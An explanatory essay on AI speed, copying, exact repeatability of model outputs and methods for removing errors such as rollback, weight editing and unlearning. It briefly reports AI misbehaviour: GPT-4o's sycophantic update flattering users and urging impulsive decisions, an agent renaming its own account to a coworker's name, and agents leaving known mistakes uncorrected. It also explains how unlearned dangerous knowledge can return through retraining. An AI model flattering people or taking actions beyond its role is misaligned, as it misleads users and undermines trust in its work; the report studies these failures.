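*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested speed directly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it adapts tests that psychologists use on people. Speed at simple mental tasks is one of ten equally weighted abilities that make up the total score.

Speed has ten tests, worth one point each. Three cover reading, writing and basic arithmetic. The other seven are:

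- finding a target in text or a picture
- spotting similarities and differences between two or more things
- reacting to a single expected signal
- reacting correctly to one of several possible signals
- noticing subtle differences in what one sees or hears
- judging which of two things is, say, larger
- moving a pointer, for instance by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds

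GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, both scored three out of ten for speed, earning points only for reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-4 mostly couldn't do the other tasks. GPT-5 could do some of them, but slowly, and it often took a long time to answer when it reasoned first. Despite the unchanged speed score, the total score for all ten abilities rose from 27 to 57 per cent.

GPT-5's score of zero doesn't show how far behind a person it was, and leading models have improved a lot since 2025. But reaction time still looks like a weakness. The quickest model to respond in Artificial Analysis's July 2026 comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, took 0.35 seconds to begin, while a person can press a button about 0.25 seconds after a light comes on. Some of the model's delay may come from the network, but Flash-Lite is a small, older model, and the strongest ones can take minutes.

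This matters when an agent uses a computer through its screen. A person can click through a familiar menu at about one click a second. An agent that looks at a screenshot and writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each click takes three seconds per click at 100 tokens a second, plus the time to process the screenshot. At Ultrafast's 750 tokens a second, the writing would take 0.4 seconds. An agent can also avoid the delay by writing a short program that does the whole job without clicking, and its writing speed helps most there.

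Robots have less room for such shortcuts. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left physical skills out of their scores. In Artificial Analysis's robotics test, models from OpenAI and Anthropic can now do most of the basic tasks, though not necessarily at human pace. Fable 5.2 could write only about 20 tokens in the fifth of a second that an arm movement takes. A robot that has to catch a falling cup needs a faster controller for its arm, even if a language model decides what the robot should do next.

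### The price of speed, and a forecast for 2030

Some companies sell a "fast mode" that runs the same model at more tokens per second for a higher price. Solmaz (2026), in *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*, explains that it costs more mainly because fewer customers share each reading of the model's weights. In February 2026 Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. Willison gives the prices as $30 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, compared with $5 and $25 for the standard version.

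The fast-mode premium on Anthropic's newest model is much smaller. Fable 5.2's fast mode writes up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The fast prices are $16 and $80 per million tokens, compared with the standard $8 and $40 (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). At Fable 5.2's highest setting, an average Intelligence Index task costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes. If fast mode doubled the whole bill and made the whole task 2.5 times as fast, the task would cost $53 and take 18 minutes, which is about an extra dollar for each minute saved.

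Specialized hardware may be a cheaper way to increase speed. James Wang, a marketing director at Cerebras, told VentureBeat that the company's published prices were in the middle or upper-middle of the range for GPU services. But Cerebras had no public price for Kimi K2.6, and Wang said that serving it kept the company from offering several other large models at the same time.

These speeds are already close to a forecast that Steinhardt made in 2023 for the language models of 2030. Steinhardt put the speed of human thought at 380 words a minute, almost exactly the speed at which GPT-4 wrote in April 2023. The median forecast was five times human speed, with a 50 per cent chance of between 0.5 and 20 times human speed. Steinhardt also expected that an operator could reach 125 times human speed by paying five times as much for each unit of computation.

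By the same measure, the standard versions of Gemini 4 Carbon (about 7 times), Claude Fable 5.2 (about 12 times) and Gemini 4 Neon (about 13 times) all write faster than humans. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast reaches 89 times human speed, and Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras reaches 116 times. Ordinary models therefore passed the median forecast about four years early, and the fastest large models have nearly reached the upper figure.

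The large gains in speed came from Cerebras's chips, which are the size of a dinner plate, rather than from the method Steinhardt described. That method, which produced the figure of 125, divides each multiplication among more GPUs and in theory makes a model 25 times faster for five times the cost. If speed rose with the square of the price in this way, Fable 5.2 would be four times faster for its doubled price instead of 2.5 times, and Opus 4.6 would have been 36 times faster for six times the price.

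The human baseline of 380 words a minute is less certain than the measured speeds of the models. People seem to think in fragments, and that figure counts only the fragments. Steinhardt also cites a figure of about 4,200 words a minute for the same thoughts expanded into full sentences. If that is the fairer comparison, Fable 5.2 writes at about the speed of human thought, and Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras writes at ten times that speed. Steinhardt warned that model and human words aren't equivalent, because models are verbose and each of their words often contributes less.

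## Experiments on repeating a skill exactly

The claim that a digital mind could repeat a skill exactly combines three abilities. The first is copying the mind's weights, which gives an employer another worker identical to the original. Computers do this perfectly and cheaply. The second is running the same calculation again to get the same performance, down to the last character. Computers can do this too, though most AI services don't. The third is repeating a success when the circumstances have changed, perhaps with a new customer or a reworded request. This is what an employer mostly wants from a skilled worker, and today's models are much less dependable at it.

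### Copying the worker

Hinton calls ordinary digital computation "immortal" because the weights are separate from the hardware. If a chip burns out, another chip can run the same weights without losing anything learned. He calls the analogue machines he describes "mortal", like brains, because their knowledge is tied to one device. Digital computation uses more energy because engineers have to give every transistor enough power to behave exactly as specified.

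Copying a model is also quick. A trillion-weight model such as Kimi K2.6 takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer that in under three minutes. Someone listening to English takes in about 13 bits a second, so hearing the same number of bits would take about 39,000 years.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, detailed the scheme for restarting a rested upload. The employer would save an emulation's state regularly, find the state in which it was most productive, and use a fresh copy of that state for each short task. If a job took longer than the productive state lasted, one copy would first learn what the job required. The employer would then save that copy and divide the job among its duplicates. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than an hour,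 but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* likewise expects most ems to be temporary copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that wages would have to cover only an em's share of the training cost. If a million copies shared a million dollars' worth of training, each copy's share would be one dollar. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* adds that a digital person could make hundreds of copies, have each try a different way of learning a skill, and then multiply only the most successful. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that a fully trained copy could replace a deleted mind at once, while a human replacement takes nine months just to be born.

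Nobody has built an emulation, but language models already work much like this. Every new conversation starts from the same weights, and a provider can run thousands at once, all sharing the cost of one training run. The claim that digital workers can be copied is therefore as well established as anything in this subject. Shulman's severalfold gain is less well established, because it comes from avoiding tiredness, and a language model does the same job well on one attempt and badly on the next for other reasons.

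### Repeating the same computation

A forward pass gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. Users can switch off the randomness by setting a control called "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. The same question should then get the same answer every time, but in practice the answers often differ.

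Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains why a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. The lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, which ran through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

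Rounding makes such differences possible. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a forward pass involves billions of additions.

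Many engineers thought the order varied because a GPU's processors work in parallel and add their results as they finish. But when Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical. The order changes for a different reason:

1. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and runs them together.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service.
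3. The software picks a fast way to divide up the work for that batch size. With a small batch, it may split one long sum among several processors and then add the partial totals.
4. Dividing the sum differently changes the order of addition, and so the rounding.
5. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the tiny difference can change which of them scores higher.
6. Every later token depends on that choice, so the two texts drift apart.

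The answer a user gets from a language model can depend on how busy the server is. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that reason at length are affected most, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

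The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. But the method was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of 34 per cent in SGLang, a popular program for running models. LMSYS also let each request carry a seed, a number from which the software derives all its random-looking choices, so that the same prompt and seed always produce the same text. Two complete training runs produced identical results.

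Exact repetition was still awkward to offer as a service. *LLM-42* (2026) found that if one request in a batch needed it, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and total output fell by 56 per cent. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had reduced the delay to between 4 and 17 per cent per token by keeping the fast methods and holding constant only the few settings that used to vary with the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large Chinese model that has exact repetition built into both training and everyday use, with little loss of speed. The slowdown is no longer a serious objection to this part of the claim.

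However, the guarantees are narrower than they sound. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and its main rival, vLLM, in four configurations. Three passed every test with a small Llama model, but all four failed some tests with Google's Gemma 3 4B. For example, the model's scores for the next token changed when the server processed a long prompt in pieces instead of all at once. Such changes don't always alter the text. Qin and colleagues' own program has a computer-checked proof and passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs more slowly than the standard modes.

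*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) got identical results as long as the type of chip, the software, the number format and the way the model was split across chips all stayed the same. An "immortal" set of weights can move to a new kind of chip and keep its skills, but it may not produce exactly the same results there.

People can't repeat a skill nearly so exactly. Churchland, Afshar and Shenoy (2006), in *A Central Source of Movement Variability*, recorded neurons in monkeys making a well-practised reach. The reaches still varied, and at least half of the variation probably arose while the brain was preparing the movement, so a steadier arm would remove only part of it.

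The brain also has a fast form of replay. Buch, Claudino and colleagues (2021) asked people to practise typing a short sequence of keys, with a few seconds' rest after each bout. During the rests, brain recordings showed the pattern for the sequence recurring about 20 times faster than people had typed it. Those with more of this replay improved more, so it seems to help people learn. Rerunning a fixed model on the same input gives the same result every time, and the model doesn't improve unless somebody trains it further on a record of the run.

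### Repeating a success

METR runs each task six times, and GPT-5 succeeded all six times on a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have done so on fewer than 2 per cent of them. So GPT-5 could perform some skills reliably, though it succeeded only occasionally on another third of the tasks.

Several studies from 2026 count how often a model succeeds on every one of a larger number of attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A simulated customer supplied details when the model asked for them. The model passed only if the company's records ended up correct, with no unwanted changes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) did eight runs of each of its auditing tasks. The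 last column below shows how often a model would have had a perfect record if it had the same chance of success on every task and every attempt:

| Tasks and model | Attempts per task | Average success | Success on every attempt | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Office, Kimi K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | under 0.01% |
| Audit, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
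| Audit, Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 66% | 31% | 4% |
| Audit, GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Audit, Kimi K3 | 8 | 29% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Audit, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8 | 28% | 18% | under 0.01% |

The best models can therefore repeat many tasks dependably, though considerably fewer than their average scores suggest. The average is also a poor guide to which model to trust. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same average on the audits, but Gemini had a perfect record on nearly a fifth of them and Kimi on none.

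Programming shows a similar gap. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when models had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best score for succeeding on all three attempts was 78.8 per cent, by Claude Opus 5, so models are fairly dependable at some kinds of work. But three attempts is a lenient test for a model that might do the same job thousands of times.

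Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether newer models repeat themselves better. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, with the randomness switched off wherever the provider allowed it. Each task received a score:

consistency = (2 × share of attempts that succeeded − 1)²

A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency stayed low across all the models, and overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved only slightly in two years. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of doing a task and so vary more between runs. But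 the formula also raises the scores of weak models, because it counts failing every time as perfectly consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that rewording the instructions without altering their meaning hurt many models' performance, while making their tools fail at random made little difference to most. Li, Ko and colleagues, by contrast, traced about 80 per cent of failures to agents that didn't recover when a tool returned an error or a search found nothing. The two results may be compatible, because an agent can often get past a random fault by trying again, but needs a different approach if a booking doesn't exist.

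Exact computation would make models more predictable without making them more skilled. Li, Ko and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, completed 11 per cent of its tasks on all 20 attempts, 11 per cent on none, and the remaining 78 per cent on some. If someone saved the seed and settings from a successful attempt at each task the model had completed, it could replay those successes and score 89 per cent every time, provided everything else stayed identical, including what the customer typed. But requests from real customers vary, and with a different name or order number the model does a new computation, which may succeed or fail.

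Exact replay also doesn't help with discovery. Cold Takes describes a scheme in which copies try hundreds of approaches and keep the best one. This works only if the copies behave differently, because a hundred exact replays yield no more information than one.

### Storing skills as procedures

A skill stored as a procedure transfers to new cases more easily than one stored as a recording. Ordinary software, for example, applies the same steps to new data. In *Voyager*, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an agent that played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and saving the ones that worked in a library. When it started in a new world with the same rules and an empty inventory, it needed about 20 rounds of prompting for each of four unfamiliar tasks with the library, and about 30 without it.

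Many AI agents now use "skills" (folders of written instructions, sometimes with ready-made programs and examples). *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours. Skills chosen by experts raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and all 18 combinations of model and agent software improved. Short, focused skills helped more than exhaustive ones. The gain was 29 percentage points in natural science but only 10 in mathematics, probably because the models had already learned more of the relevant methods in training.

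When three agents had to write their own skills before starting work, they scored 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills at all. Some of the instructions they wrote were wrong but confidently worded, some went unread, and writing them took effort away from the task. Even expert-written skills can hurt performance. *SoK* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of *SkillsBench*, skills lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks, by 39 points in the worst case. This can happen when a model already does a task well and the instructions conflict with its own method.

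Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, think that *SkillsBench* makes the test too easy. One of its tasks is to find the days on which certain water-monitoring stations recorded floods. The three skills supplied with it explain how to download the water levels, give the web address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting flood days, which leaves little to work out. The designers of *SkillsBench* did try to exclude skills that gave away a task's solution, so the dispute is about how general a skill has to be. Liu and colleagues then made the conditions more realistic in stages and recorded how Claude Opus 4.6 did:

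| Skills available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Experts' skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| Experts' skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2% |
| The same, mixed with irrelevant skills | 43.5% |
| A search of 34,000 skills, including the experts' | 40.1% |
| A search of 34,000 skills, without the experts' | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

The 20-point advantage shrank to three points when the agent had only skills that weren't written for the task. Two other models did slightly worse with the skills they found than with none. This was partly because agents didn't open the right skills. *SkillsBench*, which includes newer models, found that agents usually did open the right ones, so this weakness may be temporary.

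On a separate set of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 57.7 to 65.5 per cent when it searched for skills and rewrote them to suit each task before starting. So stored skills do transfer, but the agent has to judge what to keep and what to change, which exact replay was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Identical copies make identical mistakes

A thousand copies of one model may all misread the same rule, whereas a person who misreads it in an office of a thousand has colleagues who read it correctly. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Claude Opus model attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on six tasks and failed every time on eight others. In one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents did not succeed on all three attempts at any task, and the same failures kept recurring.

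This limits what an employer can gain by having copies check one another. Suppose three workers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If the three are exact copies doing the same computation, they always agree, and the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Ordinary models, with their random choices, fall somewhere in between. Making them exactly repeatable removes the chance that one copy will get the right answer when the others fail. Under Qin and colleagues' definition, a system that gives the same wrong output every time still counts as repeatable.

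However, if an employer's workers are identical copies, a correction that works for one works for all of them, provided somebody can find it.

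## Experiments on removing errors

Engineers can erase a mistake from an AI system in four ways. They can return the whole system to a state that they saved before the mistake. They can delete the mistake from the working record, the text of the job so far, which a language model works from as it writes each new token. They can edit a few weights to change one fact or habit. Or they can retrain the model, either briefly, to suppress something it has learned, or from scratch without the material that taught it. This is how the four compare, best first:

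| Operation | How well it works |
|---|---|
| Returning to a saved state | Restores the system exactly, but loses later improvements and changes nothing outside the system |
| Deleting errors from the working record | Usually helps, though the model may make the same mistake again |
| Retraining | Works well from scratch, at great cost; brief retraining mostly hides the knowledge |
| Editing weights | Often fails in realistic tests and can disturb other facts |

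Sotala mentions editing a tired upload's brain state to remove the effects of fatigue, as an alternative to restarting it from a rested copy. Unlike a restart, which requires only an old copy, editing requires knowing which parts of the brain state encode the fatigue and what else those parts do. Researchers can't yet answer that kind of question reliably even for a small language model.

### Returning to a saved state

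In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. OpenAI fixed this by restoring the previous version, which nobody can do with a person's personality. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

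The rollback also removed anything good in the update, which OpenAI had meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. *EvoUndo* (2026) measures this kind of loss in agents that modify their own supporting software. In each of 300 tests, the software had been changed twice, and the aim was to undo the first change and keep the second. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 times because it also erased the second change. Saving only the values that the first change touched worked every time when the two changes affected different parts of the software, but only 159 times out of 300 when they affected the same part.

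Snapshots are fast enough for everyday use. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), they slowed a programming agent by 14.5 per cent, or about 1.8 seconds per operation. But they restore only the agent's own files, so they can't undo a sent email or a server rental. The paper proposes that the software should have a reverse action for every action it permits, to use when a snapshot isn't enough. It could then cancel the server rental, but no action exactly reverses sending an email.

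*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories from one job to the next, calls rollback the rarest of the capabilities it examines. To repair the damage from a false memory, an operator needs to know which decisions the agent based on it, and most systems don't record this.

Restoring an earlier state also doesn't stop a system from making the same mistake again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and trace each failure to its origin. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. These figures are approximate, because Claude had high confidence in only 38 of its 95 analyses.

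Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory wouldn't have changed the account's name back.

### Errors in the working record

A mistake in the working record can lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

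Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete half the time is:

steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

If its accuracy stays constant, a model that is right on 99 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that is right on 99.9 per cent has an even chance of completing about 693. Sinha and colleagues tested models with 4 to 32 billion weights, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. Their accuracy on each step fell as the task went on.

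The growing length of the text could have caused this. To test that, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that old mistakes didn't affect the score directly. When all the earlier answers were right, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because language models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, a record full of errors makes them more likely to produce further errors. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

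Deleting the errors helps. When the researchers cut the record to the last few turns, a model with 12 billion weights kept going for longer, and it did better as the record got shorter. This works because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. It wouldn't suit a job in which the model has to remember something from much earlier. It also can't correct a total that is already wrong, because the model has to keep the latest total.

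Reasoning removed the effect in this task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were about as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Most leading models now reason first, so the effect is probably weaker in them, but it may persist in longer and messier jobs. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents and judged that something similar had happened in about 20 per cent of the failures on general research questions, 33 per cent in online shopping and 48 per cent in simulated household chores. They concede that these judgements are subjective.

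*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines deletion with a saved state. When an agent decides that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point in the job. The system restores the agent's files and working record to that point, then adds a note from the agent about the failed attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong. The agent needs this note because it would otherwise have no more information than it had the first time. In a test on 82 engineering assignments, GPT-5.4 completed 62 per cent when it carried on after each failed check. Rewinding beat both carrying on and starting again with notes, for GPT-5.4 and for its smaller version.

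### Editing a single fact

If a mistake is in the weights, every new conversation starts with it, and clearing the working record doesn't remove it. Training a language model adjusts a huge number of weights together, so one fact leaves small traces in many weights, and each weight carries traces of many facts. A database, by contrast, stores each fact in one place, where a clerk can correct it.

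The best-known method for editing a fact is ROME, from 2022. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea behind it. Researchers first replace the signals inside the model, layer by layer, with signals from a different input, and see which replacements change the answer most. These are usually in a small group of middle layers. In these layers, the subject's name produces a pattern of signals called a key, and the weights turn the key into another pattern, called the value, which leads to the answer.

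ROME edits a model to answer that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux was English. It finds the key for her name, works out a value that would lead to "English", and changes one layer's weights just enough so that the key produces that value. A follow-up called MEMIT edits many facts at once.

The same weights also process the keys of other facts, so the edit affects those as well:

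change in another fact's value = overlap × (new value − old value)

The overlap measures how much the two keys have in common. It is 1 for the edited fact and 0 for a fact whose key shares nothing with the edited fact's key. A fact with an overlap of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change, which may or may not be enough to alter the model's answer.

Baser and colleagues tested whether editing one fact in a model disturbs other facts more when the model represents them similarly. Using five editing methods on three models with up to 8 billion weights, they measured how similarly a model represented two facts, then edited one and measured how far the other shifted. The rank correlation between similarity and disturbance was between 0.7 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Facts with similar representations needn't be related in meaning, so an edit about politics can change an answer about music.

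Editing corrects far fewer of a model's errors than early tests suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers to ordinary questions, and report a success rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in older tests. The older tests fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut the answer off at the right length, so a model that gave the right answer and then contradicted it could get full marks. ROME did better than most of the methods, correcting 58.5 per cent of the answers, but only 41 per cent when the questions were reworded. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10 per cent.

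Even a successful edit may not usefully change a model's knowledge. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), researchers edited models with negative statements, such as that a person's mother tongue is *not* English. The models still tended to answer "English" when asked for the person's mother tongue, and also gave that answer when asked what it was not. The edits seem to have linked the person's name to the word "English" without adding any information about the person.

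Newer methods do less damage but rarely update the other facts that follow from an edit. A model that learns who a man's father is should also be able to name his sister. *SUIT* (2025) made 100 single edits about well-known subjects and tested what else changed. On a test of whether the model kept facts that should have stayed the same, MEMIT scored 7 per cent and a later method, AlphaEdit, scored 100 per cent. But AlphaEdit got only 21 per cent of the logical consequences right, and SUIT's own method got 26 per cent.

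### Unlearning a subject

Unlearning tries to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, usually by training the model a little more. By the usual standard, given in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the model should then behave like one trained from scratch without the material. Asking it questions isn't enough to check this, because it may still have knowledge that its answers don't reveal, so researchers retrain it briefly and see how much of the knowledge returns. A model that still has the knowledge recovers it faster than one that has to learn the subject from the beginning.

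In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most removal methods lowered accuracy on the removed material to below 40 per cent, close to the 35 per cent expected from guessing. Most models then recovered some accuracy when trained on similar but different material. Accuracy rose above 45 per cent after one pass and to about 50 per cent after five.

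*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about dangerous biology and hacking. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model to scramble its internal signals when such a subject comes up. After brief retraining, the RMU model's accuracy rose by 27 percentage points, and a variant's rose by 30. Some other versions regained very little, but only because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities. A test that measured only whether the knowledge returned would have ranked those damaged models as the most secure.

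Later training can restore removed knowledge even when it isn't about the removed subject. According to *BLUR* (2025), models that had unlearned biology from research articles regained some of it after training on harmless general-purpose text. They regained more when the new text overlapped more with the old. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that harmless retraining restored the knowledge in most of the models it tested. So a company could remove knowledge from a model, then accidentally restore it by updating the model for an unrelated reason.

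Some recent methods hold up better. The method in *Metamorphosis Representation Projection* kept accuracy below 40 per cent even after five passes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had forgotten equally well and found that its technique reduced how much of the forgotten material returned. In both cases, though, the method's inventors also chose the attacks.

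Unlearning can also remove knowledge that was meant to be kept. Removing knowledge of virology, for example, may make a model worse at answering questions about allergies. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, used Claude to write more than 350,000 questions on topics at varying distances from 584 subjects connected with biological weapons. They then tested eight unlearning methods. All eight reduced accuracy most on topics near the target. Accuracy recovered further away for nearly all of them, but it stayed low at every distance with TAR and GradDiff.

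The same methods also removed too little. Accuracy fell much further on the standard test questions than on differently worded questions about the same topics, so a model could appear to have forgotten a subject on the usual test while still knowing a good deal about it. Rinberg and colleagues add that some side effects are unavoidable. A model can sometimes work out a removed fact from harmless ones, and then removing it completely would mean removing the harmless facts too.

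### Leaving the material out of training

A model can't recover what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what models with other protections could withstand. They were no worse at unrelated tasks, but they could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

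This is the best evidence that any method can keep a subject out of a model's weights. The method is less useful for correcting an existing model, because the developer has to know which documents taught the mistake and train the whole model again. Identifying those documents is feasible for anthrax but much harder for a bad habit of reasoning, such as Sotala's example of predicting a company's growth from its past growth, because a model could pick up the habit from almost any text that reasons that way.

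### How people forget

Brief retraining has a close parallel in animals and people. Ivan Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at a signal that came before food. When he repeatedly gave the signal without food, the dogs gradually stopped salivating, which psychologists call extinction. After a rest, the signal made them salivate again. Later experiments found that animals can also regain an extinguished response when they return to the place where they learned it. Similarly, a person who has overcome a fear in a therapist's office may feel it again at home. Most psychologists conclude that extinction mainly adds new learning that competes with the old, much of which survives.

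Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the nineteenth century, found that he could relearn a forgotten list of syllables in less time than he had first taken to learn it. Researchers who retrain an "unlearned" model are looking for much the same effect.

On this evidence, digital minds have no clear advantage over people in removing one habit while keeping everything else. Their advantage is that someone can keep a copy made before the habit formed.

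### Finding the error first

All four operations require a person or program to detect the mistake. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

AI agents often miss mistakes that they have the evidence to catch. In half of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error occurred in the first fifth of the job. In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it.

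Sinha and colleagues tried an obvious remedy on the running-total task. They told the model to check its previous total before each new step and, if necessary, add everything up again. Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checking used up the space available for text, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

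A careless check can even make matters worse. Suppose a model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly. On reviewing its work, it fixes five of its ten mistakes but also changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones:

90 + 5 − 9 = 86

The model has found half its errors but still ends up with a lower score. A review by an identical copy may not help either, since the copy is likely to miss the same errors.

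Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, separated noticing a mistake from repairing it. They collected 129 real mistakes by AI agents, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line, and had up to 12 models take over immediately after each one. A model received either no help, a notice that something had gone wrong, the location of the mistake, or guidance on how to repair it. A full recovery required the model to correct the mistake, do no further damage, finish the job and, where there was a customer, be honest about what had happened. The best model recovered fully in 16 per cent of cases without help and 27 per cent with repair guidance.

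Agents often failed to correct a mistake even when they knew about it. In one of the three test environments, telling them about the mistake and its location made almost no difference. Guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs where Dokme and colleagues had confirmed that a repair was possible. Some models then undid their own corrections later in the job. In another environment, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original mistake in place, including cases where the customer had paid twice. No action available to the agent could repair 15 of the 129 mistakes. Ten of the 12 models were ones anyone can download, so the strongest commercial models may do better.

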